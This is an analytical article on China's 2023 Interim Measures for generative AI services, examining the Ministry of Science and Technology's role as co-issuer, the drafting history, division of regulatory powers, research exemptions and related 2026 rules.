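# The Ministry of Science and Technology as co-issuer of China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services

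## What the Interim Measures are and how they were made

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures) are binding Chinese rules for chatbots, image generators and other systems that produce text, pictures, audio or video on request. *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai, 2023), a lawyer's comparison of the draft and final texts, describes them as China's first rules specifically for such services. Seven central government bodies issued them jointly in July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the drafting. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), whose field is research policy rather than online content, was one of the other six.

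The official Chinese text is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), published by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an unofficial English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Nearly all the specific duties fall on "providers", though users have some obligations too, since Article 4 covers both providing and using a service. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service, including through a programming interface (API) that lets others build on it. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they cover a foreign company that serves the mainland public but not a laboratory that keeps its model in-house. Under Article 20, the CAC is to have other bodies take technical measures against a service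 from abroad that breaks the rules.

The text has 24 articles in five chapters. Chapter I (Articles 1 to 4) gives the purpose, scope and general limits, including a duty to prevent discrimination and bans on content that incites subversion or separatism. Chapter II (Articles 5 to 8) covers developing and governing the technology. Articles 5 and 6 are encouragement clauses, in which the state encourages or supports something without placing a duty on a named body, while Articles 7 and 8 put duties on providers over training data and its labelling. Chapter III (Articles 9 to 15) covers running a service, including agreements with users, protection of what users type in, labels on generated images and video, removal of illegal content, and complaints. Chapter IV (Articles 16 to 21) covers supervision and penalties, including the security assessment and algorithm filing required of services that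 can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Chapter V (Articles 22 to 24) contains definitions, a reminder about licences and foreign investment, and the starting date.

### Rank in Chinese law

The Interim Measures are a joint departmental rule, a binding rule that several central government bodies issue together. China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), an English version of the statute on law-making, sets out how such rules rank. The constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass, and then administrative regulations, which the State Council (China's cabinet) makes. Departmental rules rank below all of these. They have equal force among themselves, each within its department's field, so a rule with seven signatories does not outrank one that a single ministry has signed. If two departmental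 rules conflict, the State Council decides which applies. It can also amend or annul any departmental rule it finds inappropriate.

Departmental rules rank low, which limits what the issuers can put in them. Such a rule must implement existing laws or State Council regulations, decisions or orders. Without a basis in one of these, ministries may not use a rule to reduce people's rights, add to their obligations or enlarge their own powers. This is presumably why Article 1 names the Measures' four parent statutes, which deal with cybersecurity, data security, personal information and progress in science and technology. The CAC's April draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, named only the first three (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Under Article 21, the authorities likewise look first to the four laws named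 in Article 1 for penalties. Where those laws provide none, the authorities may only issue warnings, criticize publicly, order corrections or suspend the service.

The State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017) requires departments to make a rule jointly when the matter falls within the powers of more than one of them and it is too early for an administrative regulation. A rule that one of them makes alone is void. The CAC may therefore have needed at least some of the other six signatures for the Measures to be valid. A signature given to meet this requirement is weak evidence that the signatory wrote, or even much wanted, any particular clause.

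The title follows from the same procedure, under which ministries generally call their rules "provisions" or "measures" and may not call them "regulations". The word "interim" was not in the title of the April draft and was added in July. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that China's leader Xi Jinping called for new AI laws and regulations at the session. Any such law would prevail over the Interim Measures where the two conflicted.

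### From the April draft to the July order

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 under its own name alone. The notice, available in machine translation as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Management Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), invited comments until 10 May through a Ministry of Justice website, by email, or by post to the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau. The comment period was 30 days, counting the first and last, which is the usual minimum under the State Council's procedure. The other ministries may well have given their views by then, because a drafting department must consult any department whose duties its rule affects.

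On 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, the CAC approved the text at its twelfth office meeting of the year. The order that brings the rules into force records this meeting and states that the six other bodies had agreed, but it gives no date for their agreement and mentions no meeting at MOST or any of the others. The heads of all seven bodies signed the order, which is dated 10 July, 48 days after the CAC's approval. It is No. 15 in the CAC's series, and under the State Council's procedure a joint rule takes its number from the lead body. The rules were published at 3 p.m. on 13 July, according to the time stamp on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), an English copy of its web page. They came into force on 15 August, which met the normal requirement to wait 30 days after publication.

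These intervals matter because the text changed so much between April and July. The Kobe University scholar 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, calls the change an abrupt turn from a draft heavy with control to a text that took more account of innovation. The dates do not show whether the change came before or during the seven weeks when the other ministries were giving their agreement. The CAC could have rewritten the draft in the six weeks between its first publication and the CAC's own meeting on 23 May. It could also have revised the draft after the meeting, since the procedure has a department's legal office amend a rule to reflect the approving meeting before the department's head signs it. Only the version that the CAC approved on 23 May would show which happened.

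### The official reasons

The official questions and answers on the rules, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, give three reasons for making them. The first is to follow the leadership's instructions, and here the document cites a line from a Politburo meeting that Xi chaired. The second is that generative AI had brought economic opportunities but also false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems and bias. The third is to carry out the four parent laws.

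China Daily's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) gives the official English wording of the Politburo line, which calls for giving importance to developing "artificial general intelligence", to "fostering an enabling environment for innovation" and to "remaining on high alert against risks". That translation may sound more ambitious than the original. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (2023) translates the same Chinese term as "general artificial intelligence" and explains it in terms of general systems, which need not match people at everything. According to GovAI, this was the first Politburo readout to promote developing such systems.

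Che's *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence* dates the meeting to 28 April, 17 days after the CAC published its draft. The first reason, the Politburo's line, therefore cannot explain why the CAC began drafting. The line could have influenced the final text, because it came while comments were still open and more than three weeks before the CAC approved the rules. Article 3 of the final rules gives equal weight to development and security, which fits the line well, but officials could be expected to cite a Politburo statement as the source of a policy whatever its real history. Nothing in the answers explains why six more bodies signed or mentions MOST by name.

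### The seven issuers

Their interests in generative AI differ a good deal:

- The CAC regulates online content and data, and handles the filing of algorithms.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and, under a reform of March 2023, supervises a new national data bureau.
- The Ministry of Education runs policy for schools and universities, including China's Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018).
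- MOST plans and coordinates national research.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) looks after industry and telecommunications; Triolo and Kania (2018), in *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, translated its three-year plan for the AI industry.
- The Ministry of Public Security heads the police, who receive security assessment reports on online services alongside the cyberspace authorities, as the law firm Zhong Lun's *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)* (2023) explains.
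- The National Radio and Television Administration regulates broadcasting. It had already joined the CAC and the culture ministry in 2019 in rules on online audio and video, prompted partly by deepfakes, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019).

The division of powers among them under the rules is a separate matter from these general portfolios.

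### The Ministry of Science and Technology in 2023

MOST had been working on AI policy for about six years when it signed the Interim Measures. That work began with a State Council plan of July 2017, which aimed to build a first-mover advantage for China in AI. DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan' (2017)* (2017) translates the plan into English. Wang Zhigang, then a vice minister of science and technology, explained it in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). He signed the Interim Measures as minister in 2023.

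MOST held the kick-off meeting for a major AI research project on 15 November 2017. USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan* describes a new office working with fifteen ministries and departments to promote the 2017 plan. It also describes the first batch of "open innovation" platforms MOST announced, which centred on Baidu for self-driving, Alibaba for smart cities and Tencent for medical images. On the same day as the meeting, MOST announced an advisory committee of 27 members, most of them academics and researchers and five from industry, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. MOST was still promoting AI in August 2022, when it and five other departments issued guidance on finding real settings in which to apply it, as Xinhua's *科技部等六部门发文以场景创新推动人工智能发展看点解析* (2022) reports.

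The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was also involved in AI ethics. In September 2021 a national expert committee on AI governance released a set of ethical norms that built on its earlier governance principles, and MOST published the full text in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). The norms contain six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and keeping AI controllable, and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, research, supply or use AI. They cover research, which the Interim Measures mostly do not, but they are ethical guidance rather than a departmental rule.

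A month before the CAC published its draft, the leadership reorganised the ministry. Xinhua's *China to restructure ministry in sci-tech self-reliance drive* (2023) reports that State Councillor Xiao Jie justified the change to legislators by saying that China faced international competition in science and "external containment and suppression" and needed a smoother system for leading research. The full plan, the CCP Central Committee and State Council's *中共中央 国务院印发《党和国家机构改革方案》* (2023), created a Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that decides on major research strategy, and had MOST serve as its working office. Qian (2023), in *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System*, describes the commission as the highest authority in science policy since March 2023, with jurisdiction over MOST.

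MOST kept basic research, national laboratories, major national science projects, research integrity and international scientific cooperation. Its planning and coordinating role grew, but it lost a good deal of operational work. Agricultural science went to the agriculture ministry, recruitment of foreign experts to the labour ministry, and policy for high-tech development and its industrial use to MIIT, along with guidance of the country's high-tech zones. Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* (2023) describes the intended result as a "leaner but more powerful" institution focused on research and development. For generative AI, the transfer to MIIT probably matters most, since it moved MOST further from companies' commercial products and left it closer to the research behind them. The national science ethics committee, previously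 a coordinating body under the State Council, became an expert committee under the new party commission.

The plan set a target of completing the changes at central level by the end of 2023. The ministry was still being reorganised when Wang signed the Interim Measures on 10 July, almost six months before that target date.

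## What co-issuing gave the Ministry of Science and Technology

Agencies that co-issue a rule put it into force jointly, with the signatures of all their heads, but they don't necessarily play the same part. According to the order that issued the Interim Measures, the CAC adopted the text, and MOST and the five other bodies agreed to it.

Article 30 of the State Council's procedure for departmental rules requires the joint signatures, and Article 18 covers joint drafting. If several units draft a rule together, the heads of all of them sign the version that goes to legal review, well before the rule is issued. The order records only that MOST agreed. This fits better with MOST having commented on another body's draft than with its having helped to write it, though a ministry can change a draft considerably through comments.

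MOST could have written a rule on AI research by itself, without the CAC, as long as the rule fell within the ministry's field and had a basis in higher law. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on amendments to the Legislation Law, explains that all ministries and commissions can issue binding departmental rules, as can agencies directly under the State Council that have regulatory authority.

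Signing gave MOST a formal share in interpreting, amending and repealing the Interim Measures. Under Article 33 of the State Council's procedure, the body that made a rule has the power to interpret it, and an official interpretation has the same force as the rule. Article 39 applies the same procedure to amendment and repeal. So the CAC would probably need MOST's agreement to reinterpret or rewrite the Interim Measures, although the procedure does not specify how seven issuing bodies would share these powers. MOST also had some leverage before it signed, because the CAC could not validly regulate shared matters alone. Under Article 24, the lead body's legal office tries to settle disagreements between departments, but MOST could have held up at least the parts that touched its own field by withholding its agreement.

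### The powers, article by article

Article 16 is the only article that gives the science and technology authorities a task by name. It lists eight authorities and has them strengthen the management of generative AI services, each according to its existing duties. Because of that limit, the article gave MOST no power over public chatbots that it did not already have.

The State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017) support this reading, and not only through their limits on departments expanding their own powers. In the English version, Article 5 requires a rule that gives an authority powers to set out the conditions and procedures for using them. Article 16 of the Interim Measures sets out neither, which would be odd if it were meant to grant power.

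Article 16 names eight authorities, including the press and publication authority, which did not sign the order. An authority therefore did not have to sign to be named in the article, and MOST could have had the same task even if Wang had not signed.

The second paragraph of Article 16 calls on the "relevant competent departments" to write rules or guidelines that sort services by type and level, taking into account the sectors where people use them. MOST's natural subject would be generative AI in scientific research, but the paragraph assigns no sector to any ministry and sets no deadline.

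Articles 19 and 21 likewise leave inspections and penalties to the relevant competent departments. Under Article 19, these departments inspect services according to their duties. Providers must cooperate and explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. They must also give whatever technical and data support the inspection needs. Inspectors must keep secrets and personal information confidential. Neither article names or excludes MOST, so whether the ministry may inspect a company's model depends on whether the service falls within its remit.

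The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) will seldom have reason to act under the Measures. They exclude research that never reaches the public, and the reform of March 2023 had already moved MOST further from commercial products. That leaves only services that are open to the public and also fall under science policy, such as an AI research assistant that a company offers to scientists at large.

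Other signatories have a stronger basis for regulating these services, partly because of the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", meaning deepfakes and other synthetic media (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*). Those rules also cover chatbots and automatic writing, so many generative AI services fall under both sets of rules. Each body in the table below can inspect and punish within its existing remit, and the middle columns show what each has beyond that.

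| Authority | More specific role under the Interim Measures | Named as an inspector in the deep synthesis rules | Signed the Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Has other bodies act against foreign services (Article 20); handles the algorithm filings that Article 17 requires | Yes | Yes |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | None | No | Yes |
| Ministry of Education | None | No | Yes |
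| MOST | None | No | Yes |
| MIIT | None | Yes, as the telecommunications authority | Yes |
| Ministry of Public Security | Police penalties for public-order offences (Article 21) | Yes | Yes |
| National Radio and Television Administration | None, but any separate state rules on film and television production take precedence (Article 2) | No | Yes |
| Press and publication authority | None, but any separate state rules on news and publishing take precedence (Article 2) | No | No |

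Only Article 20, on foreign services, gives a power to a single named body, the CAC, though it does not identify the "relevant bodies" that the CAC is to notify.

### Where the CAC's name went

The April draft had given the CAC a more visible place. A comparison of the two texts by the law firm Han Kun, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), makes it possible to follow each mention:

- Draft Article 6 had providers submit a security assessment to the CAC before launch. Article 17 of the final text requires an assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and names no recipient.
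- Draft Article 7 made training data subject to the CAC's further requirements. The final Article 7 refers to those of the relevant competent departments.
- Draft Article 17 had providers supply information at the request of the CAC and the relevant competent departments. In the final Article 19, on inspection, only the relevant competent departments remain.
- Draft Article 18 let users report bad output to the cyberspace authorities or the relevant competent departments. The final Article 18 keeps only the latter.
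- Draft Article 20 had the cyberspace authorities and the relevant competent departments punish violations. The final Article 21 again keeps only the latter.

The July text names the CAC in only two places, the list in Article 16 and the power over foreign services in Article 20. Removing its name elsewhere shifted little power from the CAC to the ministries, because the CAC is itself a "relevant competent department" and most of the affected articles had already used that phrase alongside its name in April. The draft's wording on penalties already allowed other ministries to act, so the deletion gave MOST little new authority. The clearest change is in Article 7, which gave authorities other than the CAC a basis for setting requirements on training data, though MOST could use it only for matters within its field.

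### The Science and Technology Progress Law

In July, the drafters added references to the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to Articles 1 and 21. These are the closest the Measures come to reflecting MOST's field. They may have been the ministry's contribution, but the addition alone does not establish that.

Citing the science law seems to have little legal effect. Article 21 only refers to penalties already in that law, so MOST could use them against a provider only if the law punishes something the provider has done and gives the ministry authority over the case. The clauses that encourage innovation did not need the citation either, since they place no burden on anyone and do not extend any department's powers. Article 3 of the April draft supported independent innovation in algorithms and frameworks, even though the draft did not cite the science law.

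Article 7 regulates training data, the part of the Measures closest to research, but its list of laws that providers must follow includes only the statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The drafters added the science law to the articles on the Measures' purpose and on penalties but not to this one, so the addition may have been a signal that the rules were also meant to promote technology. That would fit the change in tone between April and July.

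### Promotion and policing in practice

Sun and Zeng compare the draft and final texts in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, published on the Future of Privacy Forum blog. They argue that the CAC plays a "less prominent role" in the final version, and they expect bodies such as MOST, MIIT and the NDRC to oversee the promotion of AI.

The disappearing mentions support the first half of this claim as far as the wording goes, but the articles don't support the second half. Articles 3, 5 and 6, which Sun and Zeng call pro-business, attribute encouragement to the state or to no particular body, and no article makes MOST responsible for promotion. Sun and Zeng's division of labour is a reasonable guess based on the ministries' existing work.

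MOST had its own means of promoting AI, which did not require a rule on public chatbots. In March 2023, before the CAC published its draft, the ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation launched a project called Artificial Intelligence for Science. According to Xinhua's *China launches project to promote use of AI in sci-tech research* (2023), the project covers key problems in basic disciplines and research needs in drug development, gene research and breeding.

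The CAC became less prominent in the text but did not obviously lose power. It kept the main enforcement tool, since providers of services that can sway public opinion still file their algorithms with it. Sun and Zeng expect the CAC to take the lead against foreign services, and they conclude that the Measures give it "additional regulatory firepower".

### The signatories from 2022 to 2026

A better test is whether MOST co-issued later rules. If the Interim Measures had brought the ministry into regulating AI services, one would expect it to have co-issued the next comparable rule.

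The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued the deep synthesis rules in November 2022. MOST, the NDRC, the education ministry and the broadcasting regulator joined them in issuing the Interim Measures in 2023. In April 2026 five bodies issued rules on human-like AI services, which simulate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that these took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), names the issuers as the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. Of the three sets of rules, MOST, the education ministry and the broadcasting regulator co-issued only the Interim Measures.

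MOST did not co-issue the 2026 rules on human-like AI, possibly because they largely exclude research tools, which left less reason to seek the ministry's agreement. Article 2 excludes services for scientific research, education and office work where these involve no continuing emotional interaction. Generative AI in 2023 was a much broader subject, so it made sense for more agencies to sign those measures.

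The 2026 rules also restore the CAC's formal primacy. Article 4 makes it responsible for coordinating governance and supervision nationwide, with other departments acting within their duties, much as Article 3 of the 2022 deep synthesis rules did. The Interim Measures have no such clause. The April draft had none either, so the other six bodies cannot have negotiated its removal after the draft was published. Among these rules, the Interim Measures look like an exception rather than the start of a retreat by the CAC.

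The 2026 rules also rely less on the phrase "relevant competent departments". Article 4 lists the authorities for development and reform, industry, public security, market regulation, and press and publication. Science and technology is missing, while the press and publication authority is again named without having signed the rules. Article 29 lets the cyberspace, development and reform, industry and public security authorities, among others, summon a company's legal representative over serious risks. Article 30 adds fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or for refusing to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan where a service has harmed someone's life or health. Both lists of authorities are open-ended, so they do not strictly bar MOST, but the ministry would find it harder to claim a role under them than under the looser 2023 wording.

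The CAC's draft of December 2025, which the news site Huanqiu published as *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), cited the science law among its parent statutes, but Article 1 of the final 2026 text does not. The law and MOST both appear in the final text of 2023 and are both absent from that of 2026, which is weak evidence that citing the law reflects MOST's involvement. The CAC cited the law in the 2025 draft under its own name alone, so a citation does not require MOST to be involved. The final text also names only four statutes and regulations, down from eight in the draft, and the Civil Code is among those dropped. This looks more like general pruning than a decision about science policy.

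### Ethics review

MOST had been active in science ethics for years, but the Interim Measures, which it co-issued, contain only a general provision on respecting ethics and do not require ethics review. Article 7 of the deep synthesis rules and Article 9 of the human-like AI rules both require providers to have a system for ethics review, although MOST signed neither set of rules.

A separate instrument filled this gap in April 2026. Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis from Han Kun, report that ten departments issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI, in force from 2 April. Reviewers look at human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. For three kinds of development work, an organisation's own review is not enough, and the competent authority must arrange a second review by experts:

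- human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems in settings that carry safety or health risks.

The list covers development, so it can apply to a project before there is any public service for the Interim Measures to regulate. Development is much closer to MOST's usual work than public services are. Duan and colleagues do not name the ten departments, so their account does not show whether MOST was one of them or had a leading role.

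The second item on the list also overlaps with the test for filing under the Interim Measures. To avoid double work, a project can skip the expert review if it already goes through registration, filing or licensing in which ethics is a condition of approval. If the CAC's filing for a service includes that condition, it would replace the experts' second review.

### The planned AI law

A national AI law could change the whole division of powers. The annex to the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023) listed a draft AI law among the bills in preparation but named no drafting body for it, although it named MOST as the drafter of a revised law on popularising science. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model law that, as Sun and Zeng describe it, would establish a National AI Office.

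Work on a comprehensive AI law has moved slowly. In its May 2026 legislative plan, the State Council called for faster work on such a law for the "healthy development" of AI, while the National People's Congress Standing Committee left the timing of deliberation open in its own plan. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026) quotes both plans in an interview with two legal scholars. One of them, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Academy, wants algorithm filing and security assessment to move eventually from departmental rules into higher law. If legislators took that advice, they would decide who runs these procedures, instead of the seven signatories of the 2023 measures.

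In 2026, officials from two bodies promised to move the AI law forward. Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, promised to speed up research on it, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. On 31 July, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi promised to speed up the legislative process, according to *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) on the technology news site TMTPost. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin's report of her remarks, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. None of these reports identifies a lead drafter. On this evidence, the NDRC seems the most likely candidate because it made the most recent commitments, with the Ministry of Justice a close second because it handles the government's legislative work.

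## Research and development: what is exempt and what is encouraged

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts some research and development, and Articles 3, 5 and 6 encourage some, but the exempt work and the encouraged work are not the same. A company that trains a public chatbot on Chinese chips is doing what Article 6 encourages but must still meet every duty on providers. Testing a model in-house on imported chips creates no obligations under the Measures, although Article 6 does little to encourage that choice of hardware.

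### What changed in Article 2

Article 2 of the April draft, translated literally, applied to those who develop or use generative AI products and provide services to the public in mainland China. The final version applies to the use of generative AI technology to provide the mainland public with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. A new third paragraph excludes industry associations, companies, educational and research institutions, public cultural institutions and professional bodies that develop or apply the technology without providing such services to the mainland public.

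The Chinese draft covers only those who research, develop or use generative AI products and also serve the public, so a laboratory that served nobody outside was probably never within its scope. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, the draft covers the research, development and use of generative AI products and, separately, services to the public. On that reading, every AI laboratory in China fell under the draft, and English readers could easily take the exemption in the final Measures for a large retreat. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls the words "to the public" an important addition, but the Chinese draft already had them.

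Lawyers and scholars differ on how much the new paragraph changed. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* describes it as a clarification. Duan, Cai and Jin's *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (2023) treats it as a real exclusion that greatly reduces the compliance burden during model development. 川島 is probably closest to the truth in thinking that it both limited the scope and made it clearer.

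The change matters most for a team building a public product it has not yet launched. The draft named development in its main sentence, so a regulator could have argued that the rules applied from the start of such a project. The final version drops that word and exempts bodies that have not provided a service to the public, which seems to include a team before launch. This reading depends on a few Chinese characters, and the official questions and answers repeat the article without explaining it.

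The exemption depends on what an organisation does, so universities are not automatically exempt. It also applies only to these Measures. In September 2023, two months after the Measures, MOST and nine other departments issued trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force from 1 December. These require organisations working on AI to set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive fields. Like the AI ethics measures of 2026, they also require a second review by experts for models that can shape public opinion and for highly autonomous systems in risky settings. A laboratory outside the CAC's rules could therefore still be subject to rules on which MOST was the lead signatory.

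### Five cases

A university laboratory that trains a model for its own tests is outside the Measures, whatever the model's size or ability, because Article 2 has no threshold for either. Laws on personal information and copyright still apply to the laboratory's data.

If the laboratory opens a chatbot to the public, it becomes a provider. Article 22 makes no exception for free or academic services. The laboratory must then meet the duties on data, content and complaints. It must also complete a security assessment and filing if the chatbot can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, Xie and Zhao (2023) advise reading that test broadly. In their experience, an open service for unspecified users may be enough to meet it.

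A limited trial falls between these two cases. Xie and Zhao warn that calling a release a test does not automatically exempt it, especially once the number of testers reaches a certain scale. The exemption looks safe for a trial with twenty colleagues but not for one with a hundred thousand strangers. Neither Xie and Zhao nor the Measures give a threshold, and the Measures do not define "the public".

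A firm that uses a model internally, for example to summarise its own documents, is exempt, but the exemption ends if it puts the same model into a service for its customers. The April draft was less clear about internal use. In June 2023 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* asked whether the draft would cover a service licensed to one private company for in-house use. Sun and Zeng think the final text only partly answers this question, but they point to an expert opinion on the CAC's public WeChat account that supported internal use.

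Selling API access to other firms is harder to classify. Article 22 counts a seller of API access as a provider, but Article 2 still requires a service to the mainland public. If a bank buys access and only its staff use the model, the seller has a good argument that it is not serving the public. If the bank puts the model into a customer service chatbot, Xie and Zhao think the authorities are fairly likely to treat the product as one offered to the public. The bank may also be a provider, because Xie and Zhao count firms that call or repackage someone else's model as providers.

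The expert opinion that Sun and Zeng cite also favoured supply between organisations, which helps the seller, but it appeared on a WeChat account and is not an official interpretation. The Measures also do not specify how far a seller is responsible for what its customers build.

Under Guangzhou's guide to filing and registration, a company that calls an already filed model through an API must register its own service if that service is open to the mainland public and can influence opinion. It does not have to submit the security assessment report that a full filing requires. The guide does not settle whether a developer that sells only to businesses must file. Such a developer may still have duties under the 2022 deep synthesis rules. Sun and Zeng note that those rules apply whether a service's users are individuals, businesses or the public.

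It is least clear whether the Measures cover a laboratory that publishes its model's weights, the numbers others need to run the model. The Future of Privacy Forum also raised this question about the draft, and the final text mentions neither weights nor open-source models. The stronger argument seems to be that publishing weights is not in itself a service under Article 2, because they generate nothing until somebody runs them. Many of the duties would also make little sense for the laboratory, which cannot protect users' inputs or stop illegal output on computers it does not control. The argument for coverage is that anyone can download the weights, and Article 22 does not limit how a provider may offer a service. A developer that also runs a public chatbot on the same model is a provider in any case.

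Practice in 2026 shows that the state tolerates such releases, but it doesn't show how the state classifies them. Two articles suggest reasons for this tolerance that don't depend on Article 2. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must not have considered it an unacceptable risk. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that the state has a reason to favour open weights because they let government, financial and military users run models offline on classified data.

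The position is clearer for a company that builds a service on published weights. It is a provider if it serves the public, and Article 7 requires it to use a foundation model from a lawful source. It may also face civil liability. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes a Chinese infringement case in which the court held that a defendant had to understand what its service generated in particular applications and bear a matching duty of care. According to the site, the reasoning suggests that modifying a model and selling its use increase responsibility.

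### How the rules reach back into development

The exemption may only postpone some duties for a laboratory that plans a public product. Articles 7 and 8 apply to providers, but they regulate work that is usually done before a service is offered.

Article 7 covers pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and later training to improve it. The data and any foundation model must come from lawful sources. The training must not infringe intellectual property rights, and using personal information requires consent or another legal ground. Providers must also take effective steps to improve data quality, which is a softer standard than the draft's.

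Article 8 applies when people label data during research and development, for example by marking which of two answers is better. The provider must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels and check samples for accuracy. It must also train and supervise the labellers.

A laboratory that collects data in January and launches a chatbot in June does not become a provider until June. From then on, inspectors can question it about the January data under Article 19, and it can answer only if it kept records while it was exempt. The Measures do not state whether a new provider must retrain a model whose data fell short, but the duty to use lawful sources would mean little if it excluded everything done before launch. 川島 likewise concludes that the final text still intervenes in development, though less heavily than the draft.

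Technical standards make these duties more concrete. A document of February 2024, which 川島 regards as the working guide to the Measures, calls for checks on source data before and after collection. If more than 5% of a source is illegal or harmful material, the developer may not use that source. Developers must also filter all their data for such material, for example with keywords.

A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and has a separate chapter on training data. CSET's translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, notes that the standard adds procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the intense competition and rapid turnover of models in China. If CSET is right, the data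 requirements may constrain developers less than the text suggests.

### What the state encourages

Article 3 of the April draft already had an encouragement clause. The final text, issued in July, expanded it and spread it over three articles.

| Subject | April draft, Article 3 | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and frameworks | Supports independent innovation | Encourages independent innovation (Article 6) |
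| Chips and supporting software platforms | No support for developing them | Encourages independent innovation (Article 6) |
| Use of the technology | Supports wide application | Encourages innovative uses in every sector (Article 5) |
| Joint work by companies, universities and others | None | Supports it in innovation, data resources, practical application and risk prevention (Article 5) |
| Computing power | Encourages priority for secure and reliable resources | Promotes sharing and more efficient use; encourages secure and reliable resources (Article 6) |
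| Data | Encourages priority for secure and reliable resources | Promotes public training data platforms and the orderly opening of public data; encourages secure and reliable resources (Article 6) |
| International work | Supports cooperation | Encourages exchange, cooperation and a part in making international rules (Article 6) |

Article 3 of the final text adds a general promise of "effective measures" to encourage innovation. It also calls for "inclusive and prudent" regulation, with rules that vary by type and level of service.

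According to 川島, Chinese industrial policy often uses the list's phrase "independent innovation" to mean promoting domestic technology, and procurement policy often uses its phrase "secure and reliable" to favour domestic products. The clauses therefore encourage a Chinese supply chain as well as research. The final text slightly softens the draft by dropping its call to give secure and reliable resources priority, but it adds chips to the list. Duan and colleagues link the incentives to American restrictions, which had made advanced chips and computing power hard for Chinese companies to get.

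Public training data could also make it easier to comply with Article 7. The China Project argues that open datasets would help developers cope with the shortage of Chinese-language text online and meet the requirement that training data be lawful.

### What the clauses are worth in law

The encouragement clauses are legally weak. Article 6 promotes the sharing of computing power but does not specify whether cloud companies, universities or state computing centres should share it, and it sets no price, budget or deadline. Article 5 supports joint research without offering a grant. The Measures provide no remedy if no ministry acts, since the penalties in Article 21 apply to providers and the right to complain in Article 18 concerns services. The official questions and answers describe the Measures as setting out "specific measures" to promote the technology, but the clauses specify only which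 activities to promote.

Scholars' proposals for an AI law show what firmer support might look like. According to 川島, a March 2024 draft included subsidies and tax relief, and a revised model law the following month added national and local project funds and special zones for AI. These were only proposals, but if they had been enacted, a company could at least have asked whether it qualified for the tax relief.

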